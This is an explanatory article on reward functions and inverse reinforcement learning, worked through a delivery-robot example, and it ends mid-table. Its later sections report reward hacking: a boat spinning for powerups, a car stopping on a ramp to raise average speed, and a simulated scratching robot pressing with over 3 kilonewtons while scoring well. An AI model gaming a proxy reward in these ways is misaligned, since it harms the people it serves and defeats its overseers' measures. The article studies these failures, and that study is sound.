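# Making an agent follow a human: written reward functions and inverse reinforcement learning

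## What it means for an agent to follow a human

In robotics and machine learning, an agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and chooses actions that affect what happens next. Self-driving cars and chess programs are both agents. An agent follows a human when its behaviour tracks what that person wants done. Engineers have two standard ways to achieve this. One is to write a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each situation and action, and have the agent maximise the total. The other is to record a person doing the task and infer a reward function that would explain what the person did. This is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Some agents lead instead, in the sense that they choose their actions for the effect on what people do or want.

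### The decision process

Both ways of following use the Markov decision process. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines this as a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition rule T, a reward function R and a discount factor γ. A state describes the current situation, such as which square of a yard a robot is standing on. The transition rule T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. On wet grass, a robot might go where it steers with probability 0.9 and slip sideways with probability 0.1. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. The reward R(s, a) is a number assigned to taking action a in state s.

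A policy, written π, is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. Running a policy produces a string of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, and the return is their discounted sum:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, and at γ = 1 a reward counts the same whenever it arrives. The robotics textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti et al., 2026) adds a technical reason for discounting. If a task never ends, a γ below 1 keeps the sum finite as long as the rewards are bounded. Since transitions can be random, one compares policies by their expected return from a given state, which the textbooks call the value of that state under the policy. An optimal policy has the highest possible value in every state.

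To find such a policy, an agent can use the fact that the best achievable value V* of a state equals the reward for the best next action plus the discounted value of wherever that action leads:

V*(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V*(s′) ]

Value iteration starts from arbitrary guesses for V*, computes the right-hand side for every state, replaces the guesses with the results, and repeats until the values almost stop changing. The agent then only has to look one step ahead and take the action that makes the bracket largest. Value iteration needs the transition rule. When the rule is unknown, reinforcement learning estimates what it needs from trial and error. Both methods take the reward function as given and do not check it against what any person wants.

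The intended reward is the reward function that would express what the person wants, though nobody has a complete specification of it. A proxy reward is whatever the agent optimises instead. Regret measures how badly a policy serves the person. It is the return of the best possible policy minus the return of the policy being evaluated, with both returns calculated using the intended reward.

Arora and Doshi use a measure closely related to regret, the difference in value between the learned policy and the expert's policy under the true reward. Regret compares the learned policy with the best possible one instead, so the two measures are equal when the expert is optimal. Arora and Doshi reject two simpler measures. Comparing two reward functions number by number is misleading because doubling every reward leaves behaviour unchanged, while two functions that agree almost everywhere can produce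 quite different behaviour. Counting the states in which two policies disagree is also misleading, since one wrong action at the critical moment may ruin the whole task. They note that computing the difference in value requires knowing the true reward. The measure can therefore be used only in test cases where someone has specified that reward in advance.

### Three yards

As a test case, suppose a delivery robot earns 10 for delivering a parcel and loses 1 for every step, without discounting (γ = 1). Two routes lead to the door. The short one takes 4 steps, 2 of them on a flower bed, and the long one keeps to a path. The owner cares about the flowers, so the owner's true reward also subtracts c = 5 for each flower-bed square the robot drives over. To the owner, the short route is therefore worth 10 − 4 − (2 × 5) = −4. In yard one, the path takes 8 steps and is worth 10 − 8 = 2. Yards two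 and three are the same except that the path is longer.

| Yard | Steps by the path | Return by the path | Return by the bed | Best route | Regret of the other route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 8 | 2 | −4 | path | 6 |
| Two | 12 | −2 | −4 | path | 2 |
| Three | 16 | −6 | −4 | bed | 2 |

The robot has to deliver by one of the two routes, so it should take the one with the higher return, even if that return is negative. We can check the formula for V* on the path in yard one. The next square has a value of 3, and moving there from the starting square gives a reward of −1, so the starting square has a value of −1 + 3 = 2. The next square's value is higher because a robot there has one fewer step left to take.

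The owner's wants are the same in all three yards, with c at 5 throughout, but the right behaviour differs. In yard three, the detour is so long that the owner would rather lose some flowers.

### Following and leading

Following means taking a person's wants as given and acting to satisfy them. In the yards, c is 5 whatever the robot does, and the robot's task is to estimate c correctly and act on it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a 2016 paper, models this as a game between a human and a robot. The human's reward function determines both players' scores, but the robot does not know that function at the start. The function is fixed, and the robot can use what the person does as evidence about it.

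Leading means choosing actions for their predicted effect on what a person will do or want. For example, an autonomous car that needs to merge can edge into the next lane so that the driver there brakes and makes room. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) uses this as its running example. It defines a new robot policy as influential if the robot's expected total reward is higher than under its initial policy, and the human departs from their baseline policy when interacting with it.

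In that picture, the robot tries to change the human's behavior while its own reward stays fixed. In most of the earlier work that Sagheb and colleagues review, the rule for how the human responds is also fixed. For example, the driver yields every time the car merges.

Their definition is based on results, while leading as defined above is a little narrower because it depends on why the agent chose the action. Any robot that works near people will change what they do. If the delivery robot takes the path every morning, the owner may start keeping it clear. That is a side effect of following, unless the robot took the path to get the owner to clear it.

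An agent that knows what a person wants may be following that person or influencing them. According to *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026), a common way to influence people is to model the human's reward, as a follower might, and then search for robot actions that steer the human into states where they are likely to act as desired. The robots in that paper combine following and influencing. They steer a person towards situations in which the person's actions reveal more about their goal, and a collaborative robot can use what it learns to help.

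In game theory, a follower is the player who reacts after the other player, the leader, commits to a plan. *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (2021) models a human and a robot in both roles. When the robot is the follower, it picks the best response to the human's plan as measured by the robot's own reward, so it reacts to the person without serving them. An agent follows a human, in the sense of acting on that human's wants, if it tries to maximise the human's reward, regardless of who moves first.

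### Writing the reward or working back to it

Writing the reward function seems the more direct of the two ways to make an agent follow a human. Somebody decides what matters, assigns numbers to it, and gives the result to an optimiser, but the numbers are hard to get right. Arora and Doshi consider a car joining a busy motorway and propose a reward of +1 for actions that bring its speed closer to that of the traffic and −1 for actions that do the opposite. This captures one part of a good merge but leaves out how much room to keep in front and behind, and each such addition requires more tuning.

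Control engineers had met the same difficulty by the early 1960s. They called a policy a "control law" and the quantity to optimise a "performance index". Their theory required the engineer to define "optimal" mathematically. *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems* (Obermayer and Muckler, 1965), a report for NASA, calls this "an obligation he can only imperfectly fulfill". In practice, according to the report, designers tried one index after another until the resulting system seemed good to them, so the real criterion was their own judgment.

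They proposed reversing the problem, as others had already done. Bellman and Kalaba (1963), in *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, started from an optimal policy and a system's constraints and asked which criterion would lead to that policy. They found ways to solve some simple cases. Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, gave the question its standard form, which is to find all the performance indices for which a given control law is optimal. Kalman answered it completely for systems with linear dynamics, a linear control law, quadratic costs and a single control variable. Obermayer and Muckler then applied the idea to people. They took published mathematical models of human operators at manual controls, assumed that the operators were optimising something, and tried to compute what it was. The data were inconclusive, though some trends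 fitted the hypothesis. They also saw that the question is meaningless unless the choice of cost function is restricted, because otherwise even an unstable system can count as "optimal".

In machine learning, the problem dates from *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998), in which Russell asked how to determine the reward function an agent is optimising from measurements of its behaviour and sensory inputs and a model of its environment. One motivation was to explain the behaviour of humans and animals, whose rewards nobody can observe directly. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) characterised the set of all reward functions that make a given policy optimal and derived three algorithms, the last for the realistic case in which only a finite number of recorded trajectories is available. The set turned out to be large, which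 remains a difficulty in the field.

Researchers have since used the older name, inverse optimal control, in different ways. Arora and Doshi describe it as recovering a map from states to actions, which is hard to reconcile with Kalman's question, while Gammelli and colleagues use it as another name for IRL.

In present-day terms, inverse reinforcement learning starts from a decision process whose reward function is unknown and a set of demonstrations, each recording a person doing the task as a sequence of states and actions. It uses these to estimate the reward function, and ordinary reinforcement learning or planning then turns the estimate into a policy. Arora and Doshi describe an early success with helicopter flight. Researchers used recordings of an expert operator's flying to infer how the operator weighed 24 features, then trained a remote-controlled helicopter on the resulting reward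 to perform advanced manoeuvres.

### Why not simply copy the person?

Behavioural cloning learns from demonstrations without inferring a reward. An engineer collects pairs of states and actions from the demonstrations, picks a model such as a neural network, and adjusts it until its predicted action in each recorded state is as close as possible to what the person did. This is supervised learning, which is also used to train programs to label photographs. Gammelli and colleagues rate behavioural cloning as simple, effective and broadly applicable.

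When a cloned agent acts on its own, its small errors compound. They take it slightly off the recorded track, where it has less data to go on and so makes larger errors that take it even further off. This problem is called covariate shift, because the states the agent meets in use are distributed differently from those in its training data. For example, if a robot is cloned from an owner who never strays from the path, its training data doesn't show how to get back to it.

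A larger problem arises when the surroundings change. Suppose the owner walks the path in yard one and the robot learns to keep to paths. That habit still works in yard two, but in yard three it leaves the owner 2 worse off, because the robot takes all 16 steps. A robot that had inferred the reward, with c at 5, would plan a new route in each yard and would cross the bed in yard three, even though the owner never demonstrated this. It could do so because the reward describes the owner's priorities independently of the yard, whereas the policy was a response to yard one.

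Arora and Doshi credit Russell with this argument and add that even a small change in the environment, such as noisier transitions, can make a copied policy unusable while the reward stays valid. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) describes a case in which a cloned policy behaves more or less meaninglessly in a new environment, even when the agent starts from the same state as before. Copying can still work when the environment stays the same. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of drivers recorded on a closed test track. Imitation is enough to do well on that track, but the inferred reward becomes crucial when the car has to drive on city streets.

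The advantage holds only if the inferred reward is close enough to the intended one. The same paper traces the error after such a move to two sources, the agent's mistakes about how the new environment works and errors in the reward inferred from the demonstrations. A robot that had inferred a c of 20 from the owner's walk in yard one would take the long path in yard three, just as the clone does. More recordings of the same kind may not fix this. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier work established that rewards can transfer when the demonstrations come from environments with sufficiently different dynamics. Expert demonstrations are hard to collect, so the paper's method aims to use fewer of them. It first cycles through the available environments to get a reliable estimate of the reward,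 then requests more demonstrations in whichever environment is expected to reduce the remaining uncertainty most.

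## Writing the reward function

In the three yards, the delivery robot's reward was 10 for a delivery, −1 for each step and −5 for each flower-bed square. An owner who had to write that reward from scratch would have no settled method to follow. Knox gives only a sketch of good practice in the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*. The designer chooses the simplest outcomes that separate success from failure, combines them in a formula, adjusts the numbers until the formula ranks outcomes as the person would, and evaluates the result. The designer may go back to an earlier step at any point.

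### Outcomes, weights and the discount

Knox's rule is to specify how to measure outcomes and leave the means to the agent. Suppose a robot has to reach a goal square as quickly as possible. If every step gives a reward of −1, the return is minus the number of steps, so the fastest route has the highest return. A reward of +1 for every step towards the goal would let the robot collect unlimited reward by moving back and forth without ever arriving. Penalising only the steps that don't lead towards the goal works as long as the goal doesn't move and the designer is right about which way is shortest.

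The reward can only use what the state and action record, so if the robot's map doesn't mark the flower bed, no value of c will protect the flowers. Things that are easy to record can still be hard to turn into a good measure. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) considered measuring a self-driving taxi's progress as the fraction of its route it has covered. On that measure, a taxi that always stops halfway does as well on average as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Knox and colleagues wrote that, as commuters, they would much prefer the taxi that cancels.

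The designer also has to decide how often the reward gives feedback. A sparse reward gives feedback only when the outcome occurs, like the 10 at the door, while a dense reward gives it on most steps. Booth, Knox and colleagues point out in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023) that the reward that matches a task exactly is often sparse and can be hard for agents to learn from. A robot that starts out moving at random seldom reaches the door, so it gets little feedback.

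The weights in a reward function express trade-offs. If c is 5 and the penalty for each step is 1, the owner accepts up to 10 extra steps to spare two flower-bed squares. Only yard three has a longer detour. Doubling every reward doesn't change the best policy, but adding the same number to every reward can change it when the task can vary in length. If the owner added 2 to the reward for every step, each step would earn +1 and the robot would do best to wander about the lawn forever.

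Outcomes are also measured in different units. A traffic offence may lead to a fine, an afternoon in court or both. Knox and colleagues suggest converting everything to money, and note a precedent in the US Department of Transportation, which put the value of a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020.

The discount factor can change the task too. Suppose the middle two of the four steps are on the flower bed. At γ = 0.8, the 16-step path in yard three is worth about −4.5 and crossing the bed about −5.0, so the robot takes the path. The owner, who doesn't discount, would prefer that it cross the bed. Knox recommends calculating how fast rewards fade. For a car that acts every tenth of a second, a reward falls to 10% of its value after about 2 seconds at γ = 0.9, 23 seconds at γ = 0.99 and nearly 4 minutes at γ = 0.999. Many learning algorithms need a γ below 1 to learn stably, so Knox advises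 keeping two discount factors, one for the task and one for the algorithm. For tasks that end, Knox would leave the task undiscounted.

The agent then trains, and the designer watches what it does. If the behaviour looks wrong, the designer changes the reward and trains the agent again.

### Goals that no reward can express

This procedure assumes that some reward function captures what the person wants. This assumption is known as the reward hypothesis, which holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives over time. *Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) quotes the hypothesis from Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning.

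*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) gives the conditions a person's preferences must meet for this to hold. Four of them are the standard axioms of expected utility theory. The person must be able to compare any two prospects, and the comparisons must be transitive. Mixing two prospects with the same third one, in the same proportions, must not change which of them the person prefers. And if the person ranks A below B and B below C, some gamble between A and C must be as good as B, a condition called continuity. Under the fifth condition, putting the same step in front of two possible futures must preserve their order and scale the gap between them by a discount factor. An owner who refused any risk of the robot hurting a child, however small the risk and however useful the delivery, would violate continuity, and no finite penalty could represent that preference.

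A reward function can also fail to express a goal because the state lacks information the goal depends on. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that no reward over states and actions can express certain tasks, and one of its examples can be adapted to the robot in the yard. Suppose the robot passes two trees on its way to the door, and the owner wants it to pass either both on the left or both on the right. The state records only which tree the robot has reached, so the reward at the second tree can't depend on which side the robot passed the first.

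Let x₁ and x₂ be what passing the first and second trees on the left contributes to the return, and y₁ and y₂ what passing them on the right contributes. If both acceptable policies are optimal, then x₁ + x₂ and y₁ + y₂ both equal the highest possible return, m, so all four numbers add up to 2m. The unacceptable policies have returns x₁ + y₂ and y₁ + x₂, which also add up to 2m. Neither can exceed m, so both equal m. Any reward that makes the acceptable policies optimal therefore makes the unacceptable ones optimal too. The owner can fix this by including in the state which side the robot took at the first tree.

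### Bonuses for progress

When an agent learns too slowly from a sparse reward, designers often use reward shaping, which adds rewards for intermediate progress. In yard one, the owner might add a bonus of 3 each time the robot enters a square halfway along the path. Stepping off that square gives a reward of −1, and stepping back on gives −1 + 3 = 2, so each loop adds 1 to the total. The robot can repeat this forever, whereas a delivery ends the rewards. Discounting doesn't necessarily prevent the looping. At γ = 0.99, the discounted return from the halfway square is about 49 for looping forever and about 6 for finishing the delivery.

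*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) quotes a 1998 paper by Randløv and Alstrøm, who rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal and did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

Klassen's slides explain a remedy from a 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. The bonus for moving from s to s′ is then

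F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose the halfway square has a potential of 3 and every other square has a potential of 0. With γ = 1, the robot gets +3 for entering the square and −3 for leaving it. These bonuses cancel over a loop, so the robot ends up with a net loss of 2 from the step penalties.

The same cancellation happens on any route. Over a run through states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, the discounted bonuses add up to

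[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

since every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the run ends in a state with a potential of 0, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The same is true in the limit if the run never ends, provided γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. That amount depends on where the robot starts and on nothing it does afterwards. Every policy's value from s₀ therefore shifts by the same amount, so the optimal policies stay optimal and each policy's regret stays the same. At γ = 1, the theorem also requires that every policy eventually reaches the end of the task. Ng, Harada and Russell proved a converse as well: a designer who doesn't know the transition rule or the underlying reward can't get this guarantee from any other kind of bonus.

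A good potential can make learning very easy. On the path in yard one, the best achievable values rise from 2 at the start to 9 on the last square before the door. If the owner uses these values as potentials, each step forward gives a reward of −1 + 1 = 0 and each step back gives −1 − 1 = −2, so the robot can find its way by looking one step ahead. An owner who knew all these values would already have solved the task, so in practice designers estimate them, for instance from the distance to the goal.

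Wiewiora (2011) gives another explanation of why such a bonus is harmless. Many reinforcement learning algorithms estimate the return for each action in each state. Wiewiora proved that an agent whose starting estimates come from the potential makes the same updates as an agent that receives the bonuses. The potential therefore acts as a first guess, which experience can correct.

According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a running humanoid robot, most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on simpler bonuses without the guarantee. Knox recommends that designers who add bonuses keep them in a separate function and plot the return with and without them during training. If the return with bonuses rises while the return without them falls, the agent is collecting bonuses at the expense of the task.

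### Eight checks on a reward

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving and studied ten of them in detail, mostly by corresponding with their authors. They devised eight checks for a reward function. Failing any of the first four checks in the table below reveals a fault, and failing any of the other four is a warning.

| Check | Sign of trouble | Finding or example |
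|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward pays for a way of behaving, with no guarantee that this is harmless | 13 of 19 publications, one of which paid the car to stay near the lane centre |
| Order of preference | The returns rank two drives the opposite way from people | 7 of 9 rewards rank a crash above staying parked |
| Risk tolerance | The returns favour gambles that people would refuse | All 9 rewards |
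| Loopholes | Trained agents keep doing something unwanted that raises the return | Racing cars stayed in the middle of the track instead of taking the best line |
| Missing outcomes | The reward leaves out something people care about | Passenger comfort |
| Double counting | Two terms measure the same outcome | Penalties for collisions and for repair costs both cover damage to the car |
| Trial and error | The designer tunes the reward to improve the agent's results | All 8 teams that described their process |
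| Incomplete description | A publication omits part of the task, such as the discount or time step | 9 of 10 publications |

The preference check takes only arithmetic and can be done without training an agent. In an example from Knox's slides, a car earns 1 for each of four stretches of road and then loses 1 for crashing. That drive has a return of 3, while staying parked has a return of 0. If those were its only options, an agent that maximised this reward would choose the drive that ends in a crash.

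Two of the nine rewards did rank staying parked above a crash, but that does not make them safe. To find out how much risk a reward allows, Knox and colleagues look for the probability p of arriving at which driving is exactly as good as staying parked:

return(parked) = p × return(arrival) + (1 − p) × return(crash)

Suppose an arrival is worth 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50, which ranks the outcomes sensibly. The equation gives p = 5/6, so driving and staying parked have the same expected return when there are five arrivals for every crash. A car that crashed on one trip in ten would have an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so driving would still score higher than staying parked. Knox and colleagues convert p into a distance, counting each crash as half a trip. If a trip is 10 km, the break-even rate is one crash every 55 km.

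They compared the results with estimates for American drivers, including a rough one for legally drunk 16- and 17-year-olds. Even the strictest of the nine rewards allowed about 2,000 times as many crashes as the estimate for those teenagers. One of the nine came from a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply, but the others concerned ordinary driving.

The designers could have raised the penalty, but in the example above it would have to be about a million to require a million kilometres per crash. An agent that has only begun to learn crashes often, and with such a large penalty it may learn to stay parked and never improve. Some algorithms also clip rewards to a range such as −1 to 1, so the penalty for a crash would be no larger than the reward for an arrival. Knox and colleagues accept that a large penalty can stall learning, but they argue that the reward defines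 the task and shouldn't depend on how well the agent currently drives. They suggest starting from a better policy, or using a small penalty early in training and raising it to its true value as the agent improves.

### How people write rewards

Trial and error is common outside driving too. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts, and 92% had designed their most recent reward function this way. To study the consequences, they used a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. Thirst returns with probability 0.1 at each step. The true score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent isn't hungry. A designer chooses four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

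Booth and colleagues first trained agents on 5,196 such reward functions. A reward's rank at γ = 0.99 barely predicted its rank at γ = 0.8, with a correlation of 0.07, where 1 would mean identical rankings. A designer who tunes a reward by watching one algorithm with one set of settings may therefore end up with a reward that works well only with that combination, which they call overfitting.

Booth and colleagues then gave 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, mostly doctoral students, an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. Of the submitted rewards, 53% failed to encode the task, because their best policies fell short when food and water were in opposite corners. Most of these rewards did work when the two were in adjacent corners. Overfitting was also common. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and whose final choice worked in the easier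 layouts, 15 (68%) had discarded a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant dropped a reward that scored 138,092 over training for one that scored 1,031 with the same algorithm.

These results all come from a single toy world, and the experts had only an hour. But 97% of participants shaped their rewards when they didn't need to, since every available algorithm could learn from the plain reward of 1 for each step without hunger.

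Booth and colleagues traced the failures to how the experts thought about reward. Most of them (83%) ranked the four conditions from best to worst and gave each a number to match. One gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. These numbers seem reasonable for single moments, but the algorithm adds them up over the whole run. The best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever without eating, which collects 0.3 at every step. To eat, the agent must walk to the food, which is up to 9 steps away in the smaller grid. Thirst returns after 10 steps on average, so the agent then has to walk back while losing up to 1 per step.

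About 30% of the experts mentioned that rewards accumulate. One of them warned against giving a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty, because the agent would collect it at the water instead of looking for food. That participant's final reward function still gave 0.5 for this condition, and it failed in the hardest layout.

Surprisingly, people without AI expertise did fairly well in the study by Rani and colleagues. Fifteen participants watched videos of a robot or a self-driving car doing a task. They then tried to specify the task, once as a goal (a list of facts that should be true at the end) and once as a table of rewards. They got 47% of the rewards right and only 18% of the goals. Many had listed facts that were true only partway through, such as the robot holding a suitcase that it later put down. When the videos showed more clearly which facts had stopped being true,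 five new participants got 73% of the goals and 67% of the rewards right. In a simplified version of the task with 15 people, both figures were 67%. Participants still preferred specifying goals, and in the main study specifying rewards took them nearly twice as long.

This doesn't show that novices write better reward functions than experts, because the tasks differed. Rani and colleagues asked for a reward that reproduced one behaviour in one setting, while Booth and colleagues required one that worked in every layout. Rani and colleagues also used worlds with no chance events, where an agent couldn't get stuck in a loop. An agent couldn't stand at the water collecting 0.3 forever, so the experts' most common mistake was unlikely to do harm.

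### Rewards written by language models

Large language models can do much of the trial and error. In Eureka, a system published in 2024, a model receives a task description and the source code of the simulated environment, then writes a batch of reward functions as short programs. The system trains a policy on each and keeps the reward whose policy performs best at the task. It then gives the model a summary of how each part of that reward changed during training, and the model writes the next batch.

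*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) shows one such round for a robot arm that has to press a button. The model wrote eight rewards. The best led to a policy that succeeded 89% of the time, and the worst to one that never succeeded. Rewards found this way typically do far better than rewards written by people. But the designer still has to define what counts as doing the task well, because Eureka uses that measure to pick the best reward.

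The paper, published in October 2026, introduces a benchmark called BIRD for comparing systems of this kind on simulated robots. Its researchers took 30 design choices, some from earlier systems and some of their own, and tested each by switching it on in existing systems. Only four clearly helped:

- showing the model the last four turns of its work
- summarising the feedback it receives
- ranking rewards by task success
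- judging each reward by the point in training at which its policy earned the most of that reward

The researchers found that many of their own ideas made no clear difference. They then combined a few simple choices into two new systems, which outperformed all six published systems they tested. Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 5 wrote the rewards.

Higher scores did not always mean better behaviour. Two of the researchers watched 257 video clips without knowing which system had produced each one, and rated how fully the robot had done the task. For most clips, they also rated how natural its behaviour looked. The correlation between their completion ratings and the benchmark's scores was 0.78 on simple tasks for a robot arm, but only 0.36 for robots that assist patients and 0.26 for humanoid robots that walk or crawl. Nine of the 67 humanoid policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's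 own reward, and the raters found all nine unnatural. To check that the reward itself was at fault, the researchers wrote two simple policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place, and both earned about as much reward as those nine.

The study was small, and both raters had helped write the paper, but one of its examples doesn't depend on their judgment. A simulated robot whose task was to scratch a patient's itch scored well on the benchmark's reward, even though at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with over 3 kilonewtons of force, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain.

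Some systems replace the benchmark score with a second model's rating of the robot's performance, based on images. The researchers doubt that these ratings are reliable when success depends on things that are hard to see. They found that the ratings differed most from the benchmark's scores on the best-performing policies, which are the most important ones to tell apart. For example, a video of the scratching robot might show the tool resting on the patient's arm but not how hard it is pressing.

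## How written rewards go wrong

A written reward is a proxy for the intended one. Where the two differ, an agent can increase the written reward by behaving in ways that serve the person badly, which researchers call reward hacking. This can happen without any malfunction, simply because the agent is good at maximising the written reward.

### Three kinds of faulty reward

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) sorts faulty rewards into three kinds. A misweighted reward covers the right things but gets their relative importance wrong. A reward with an ontological error uses a different measure for the same thing, such as average speed in place of travel time. A reward with a scope error is measured over too small an area or too short a time. For example, a city that monitors traffic speed only on its highways may push congestion onto local streets.

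Suppose the delivery robot's owner forgets about the flowers and writes a reward of 10 for the delivery and −1 for each step. In yard one, the route across the flower bed has a written return of 10 − 4 = 6, while the path has 10 − 8 = 2, so the robot crosses the bed. The owner values that route at −4 and the path at 2, so the regret is 6. Pan and colleagues count a missing cost as an ontological error, though one could equally call it a cost with a weight of zero.

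Suppose the owner remembers the flowers but sets c by trial and error in yard one, and stops at 3. Crossing the bed then has a written return of 10 − 4 − (2 × 3) = 0, so the robot takes the path, as it should. Any c above 2 would have passed this test. In yard two, the path has a written return of −2 and the bed still has 0, so the robot crosses the bed and the owner loses 2.

| Yard | Written return by the path | By the bed, flowers left out | Regret | By the bed, c = 3 | Regret |
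|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Two | −2 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Three | −6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neither fault shows up in yard three, because the owner wants the robot to cross the bed there. An owner who tested only in that yard would have no reason to change the reward.

A robot can also fail when its reward is right. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes reward hacking, which is already visible in training, from goal misgeneralization, in which an agent trained on a correct reward learns a slightly different goal and the difference appears only when conditions change. A robot trained with c = 5 in yard one alone might learn to keep to paths. It would then fail in yard three as the cloned robot did, and rewriting the reward wouldn't help. The robot with c = 3 is a borderline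 case, since its reward is wrong but its behaviour in yard one doesn't show it.

### The boat race and the merging cars

Examples of reward hacking are older than the theory. In 2016, Clark and Amodei described an agent in a boat-racing game that spun its boat in circles collecting powerups instead of following the track (summarised in Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022, *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*). In Pan's terms this is an ontological error, because collecting powerups is a poor measure of racing. Randløv and Alstrøm's simulated bicycle got stuck in a similar loop.

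Researchers have mostly shared such stories informally. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised the people working on them. Some are discoveries, such as a famous move in the board game Go, and others are cases where an agent did what the task literally specified but missed its purpose. People remember these cases because they are odd, so we can't use the collection to estimate how common reward hacking is.

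Pan and colleagues studied the problem more systematically. They wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting COVID restrictions, dosing insulin and playing an Atari game. For each faulty reward, they also specified a true reward, which the agents never trained on. They then made the agents more capable, mainly by enlarging their neural networks, and measured both rewards. In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the faulty one rose: one of the four misweighted rewards, three of the four ontological errors and the only error of scope.

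In one of the traffic tasks, cars join a highway from a ramp. A learned policy controls some cars and a model of human driving controls the rest. The true reward favours short commutes, and the proxy is average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped their car on the ramp and never merged. Stopping can raise the average speed. Suppose there are 19 cars on the highway and one on the ramp. If a merge slows every car to 25 metres per second, the average is 25. If the ramp car stands still and the others continue at 30, the average is 28.5, even though the ramp car never completes its commute.

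The COVID agent's proxy reward covered public health and the economy but left out political cost. The larger network brought in restrictions earlier than the smaller one, before hospitals showed clear signs of an outbreak. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, but the public would have seen little reason for the early rules.

The insulin case is more debatable. The proxy measured health risk, and the larger networks reduced that risk, but they used so much insulin that the treatment cost more than the emergency visits it prevented. Pan and colleagues treated expected cost as the true reward, with a poor patient in mind. A patient who could easily afford the insulin might prefer the larger networks' treatment, so whether the proxy was faulty depends on whose preferences the agent is meant to follow.

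In four of the five cases, the true reward dropped suddenly at a certain network size, where the behaviour changed in kind, as when the ramp car stopped merging. These changes, which Pan and colleagues call phase transitions, were hard to predict from the results of smaller networks. A good correlation between proxy and true reward also offered little protection. Over 30 runs of each policy, the two were positively correlated in most of the cases tested, including cases in which agents hacked the reward.

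Training length mattered as well as network size. In the Atari game, a proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement did no harm as the networks grew, but longer training on it raised the true reward at first and then lowered it. The researchers made all nine rewards faulty on purpose, so five in nine doesn't estimate how often designers fail when they try to write a correct one.

### When a proxy is safe to maximise

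Skalse and colleagues asked when raising a proxy could ever lower the true reward. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of policy π under one reward function and J₂(π) its expected return under another. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Two reward functions are hackable if there is a pair of policies where switching from the first to the second is an improvement under one reward and a loss under the other. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable.

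Their first example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. A written reward that gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable, because it never reverses the owner's ranking of two sets of rooms. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together, while the owner prefers the bedroom and kitchen. Roughly, a designer can safely leave things out if together they matter less than any one thing that remains.

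That robot has only eight policies, one for each set of rooms. Once an agent can also randomise, almost every proxy becomes hackable. For example, suppose yard one has c = 3 instead of 5 and a third route that wanders around the lawn for 16 steps without touching the flowers.

| Route in yard one | Return to the owner | Written return, c = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Path | 2 | 2 |
| Flower bed | −4 | 0 |
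| Wandering | −6 | −6 |

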